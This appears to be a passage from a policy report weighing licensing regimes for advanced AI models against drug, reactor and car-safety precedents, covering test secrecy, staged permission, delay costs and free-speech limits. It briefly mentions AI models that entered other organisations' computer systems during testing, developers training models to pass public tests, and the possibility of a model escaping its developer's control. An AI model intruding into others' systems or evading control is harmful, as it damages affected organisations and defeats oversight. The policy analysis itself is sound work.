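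Regulators must also decide whether to publish their tests. Developers can train a model to do well on a public test, just as some carmakers strengthened only the side of the car they expected testers to hit. Keeping tests secret doesn't fully solve this problem. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated the AI market and found that hiding test questions brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further apart on a few. The simulation was simplified and meant to suggest hypotheses, so it is weak evidence about real developers. A clearer drawback of secrecy is that a company refused approval can't easily show that the test was wrong.

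### Whether harm begins only after release

In 2026 several leading developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent this.

Drug law already addresses some harm before sale, since the FDA reviews trial plans and can pause or block trials through clinical holds. An AI equivalent would require companies to get permission before running risky tests or using a model internally. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, comes close to this. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before the companies used them internally or released them, according to Hashim and colleagues.

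Reactor licensing begins earlier still, because the NRC must give its approval before construction starts. This is in one way a better precedent for AI, since a model can do damage while its developer is still working on it. But the NRC can calculate from a reactor's design how the finished plant should behave. Nobody can do this reliably for an untrained model, and Salvador warns that new abilities can appear unexpectedly. A reactor also can't melt down until its operators load the fuel, while training has no equally clear point at which the danger begins.

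The NRC's approach therefore fits the developer's facilities better than the model. Before training, a regulator could check whether outsiders could steal the model, whether test computers were properly cut off from the internet, and who could stop the work. It could then require pauses during training, as Canada's licence for the BWRX-300 reactor does during construction.

Some members of Congress want to go further. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes a bill that would require laboratories to get a permit to work on advanced AI and give a new federal department complete access to their data centres. To enforce any rule of this kind, officials would have to notice unlicensed work. They might track the many chips needed to train a very large model, but a company could use a finished model internally without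 outsiders knowing. Salvador lists such unapproved use among the main obstacles to his plan, and embedded evaluators would help to detect it.

### Whether a wrong approval costs more than delay

OpenAI objected that the government's review of GPT-5.6 kept the company's best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer networks. The general release came 13 days after the limited one, a short delay by the standards of drug review. A model that waited a year, as many new drugs do, would probably be out of date before anyone could use it.

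Estimates by Philipson and colleagues suggest that patients gained more from faster drug reviews than they lost. Advocates of requiring approval for AI models reply that an AI model could do far more harm than any single drug. Suppose a month's delay costs society $2 billion in lost benefits and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if the review lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points.

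Nobody knows how much a month of testing lowers the chance of a disaster. It might do very little if the tests are poor. Carpenter and Ezell describe this deep uncertainty, which weakens confident claims on both sides.

Delaying a model's release also loses much of its value if a foreign developer soon publishes an equally capable open model. Even a few weeks' delay could help, though, since companies could use the new model to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had access to the model. The June order's early access for trusted partners partly serves this purpose.

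A mistaken approval matters less if a regulator can reverse it. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone because it ran the model on computers it controlled, but it could not have recalled the weights if it had published them. The case for accepting delay is therefore much stronger for open models, and for any model that might help someone cause harm too great to repair by withdrawing the model later.

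### Whether a regulator could judge the evidence

CAISI has few staff and can't match industry salaries. One proposal would require it to evaluate models before release but let developers go ahead if it missed a deadline. In a June 2026 comment, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that this requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to keep up. American drug law had the same weakness until the 1962 amendments ended automatic approval of drugs the FDA hadn't ruled on in time.

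Even a well-staffed agency would have to decide how safe a model must be. Salvador acknowledges that someone must still write a complete list of requirements and find a reliable test for each. Without these, an agency could approve a model because it had found nothing wrong, or refuse every model because nobody could prove it safe.

According to AI Now's history of drug regulation, the FDA began judging applications before the science of drug testing was mature, and the need for approval led companies to pay for much of the research. Carpenter and Ezell similarly describe the agency's standards as developing together with pharmacology. A new AI regulator might improve in the same way if companies had to submit their evidence.

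A few animal tests in 1937 could have shown that Elixir Sulfanilamide was poisonous, but AI evaluators have no equally simple test for whether a model will escape its developer's control. At first, an AI regulator could make well-founded decisions about a few abilities, such as hacking or helping with biological weapons, and about the developer's security. The evidence would not support a general finding that a model was "safe".

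### Entry barriers, free speech and political control

Two critics whom AI Now quotes, Thierer and Chilson, call AI licensing a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". Besides causing delay, licensing can favour large companies. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can employ a department to prepare applications, while a new competitor may run out of money before it gets an answer. Even AI Now, which favours strong regulation, describes the FDA as a clear example of how regulatory hurdles hinder competition.

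Limiting approval to the most expensive models would exempt most small companies. But Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval may work best in an industry with few firms, so a regulator might come to prefer that kind of industry. The White House framework is unpublished, and according to Fortune, the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access. This uncertainty already puts smaller developers at a disadvantage, which published rules would partly remove.

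Free-speech law could be a greater obstacle in the United States than in Europe. US courts are very suspicious of prior restraint, which requires people to get the government's permission before they publish. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that export licensing for encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. The decision is therefore not binding, but a developer who wanted to publish open weights would surely make the same argument.

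The government could answer that it was regulating what a model can do, not the ideas it expresses. That argument is stronger for a rule about breaking into computers than for one about political bias or misinformation. AI Now suggests that a rule triggered by sale may be legally safer than one triggered by marketing, because marketing is speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed film licensing only if the censor decided quickly and a court could promptly review the decision. Any AI licence that restricted speech would probably need similar safeguards.

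Approval would also give politicians a new power over companies they dislike. The Center for American Progress imagines a president holding back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own, or giving a favoured political party early access. It still wants Congress to let the government restrict dangerous models temporarily, with public disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic took a similar position after the June export controls, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law (*Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026)).

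### Self-certification and staged permission

Governments could instead regulate AI models the way the United States regulates car safety. Developers would certify that their models met published standards, and an agency would test models already in use and order developers to withdraw any that failed. This would avoid the delay of waiting for approval and make political favouritism harder.

Self-certification would work better for AI models than for cars in one respect. A car recall depends on owners bringing in their vehicles, whereas a developer can within hours withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. But certification needs objective standards, which AI mostly lacks. Withdrawal also can't recover weights that have been published or stolen, and it comes too late if the first serious failure is a catastrophe. Self-certification therefore suits models whose likely harms are limited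 and reversible.

Staged permission is closer to how the FDA handles a drug before approval, when a few people take it first and hundreds or thousands take it later. The regulator makes several smaller decisions, each based on evidence from the previous stage.

| Stage | What the regulator could examine | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Security, test plans, power to stop the work | Reactor construction permit |
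| Use inside the company | Tests of the saved model, monitoring of its work | FDA review before human trials |
| Release to selected users | Internal incidents, attempts to defeat the safeguards | Small clinical trials |
| General release | Reports from selected users, repeat tests | Drug approval |
| Publication of weights | What the model can do without safeguards | No close precedent |

Publishing the weights comes last in the table because it is the only step that nobody can undo. Before asking to publish them, a developer could run the model on its own computers for months and correct the faults that users found.

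GPT-5.6 went through something like the third and fourth stages, but without public criteria for moving between them. Selected users may also not use a model the way everyone else would. A bank's security team is unlikely to try what a criminal would, so a trial period without incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Each stage also takes time, so a regulator that required all five for every model would bring back the delays that critics fear.

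If a regulator required permission only for models with specified dangerous abilities, most models could skip most of the stages. The developer would often be the first to know about such an ability, so the law would need to penalize hiding it. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months.
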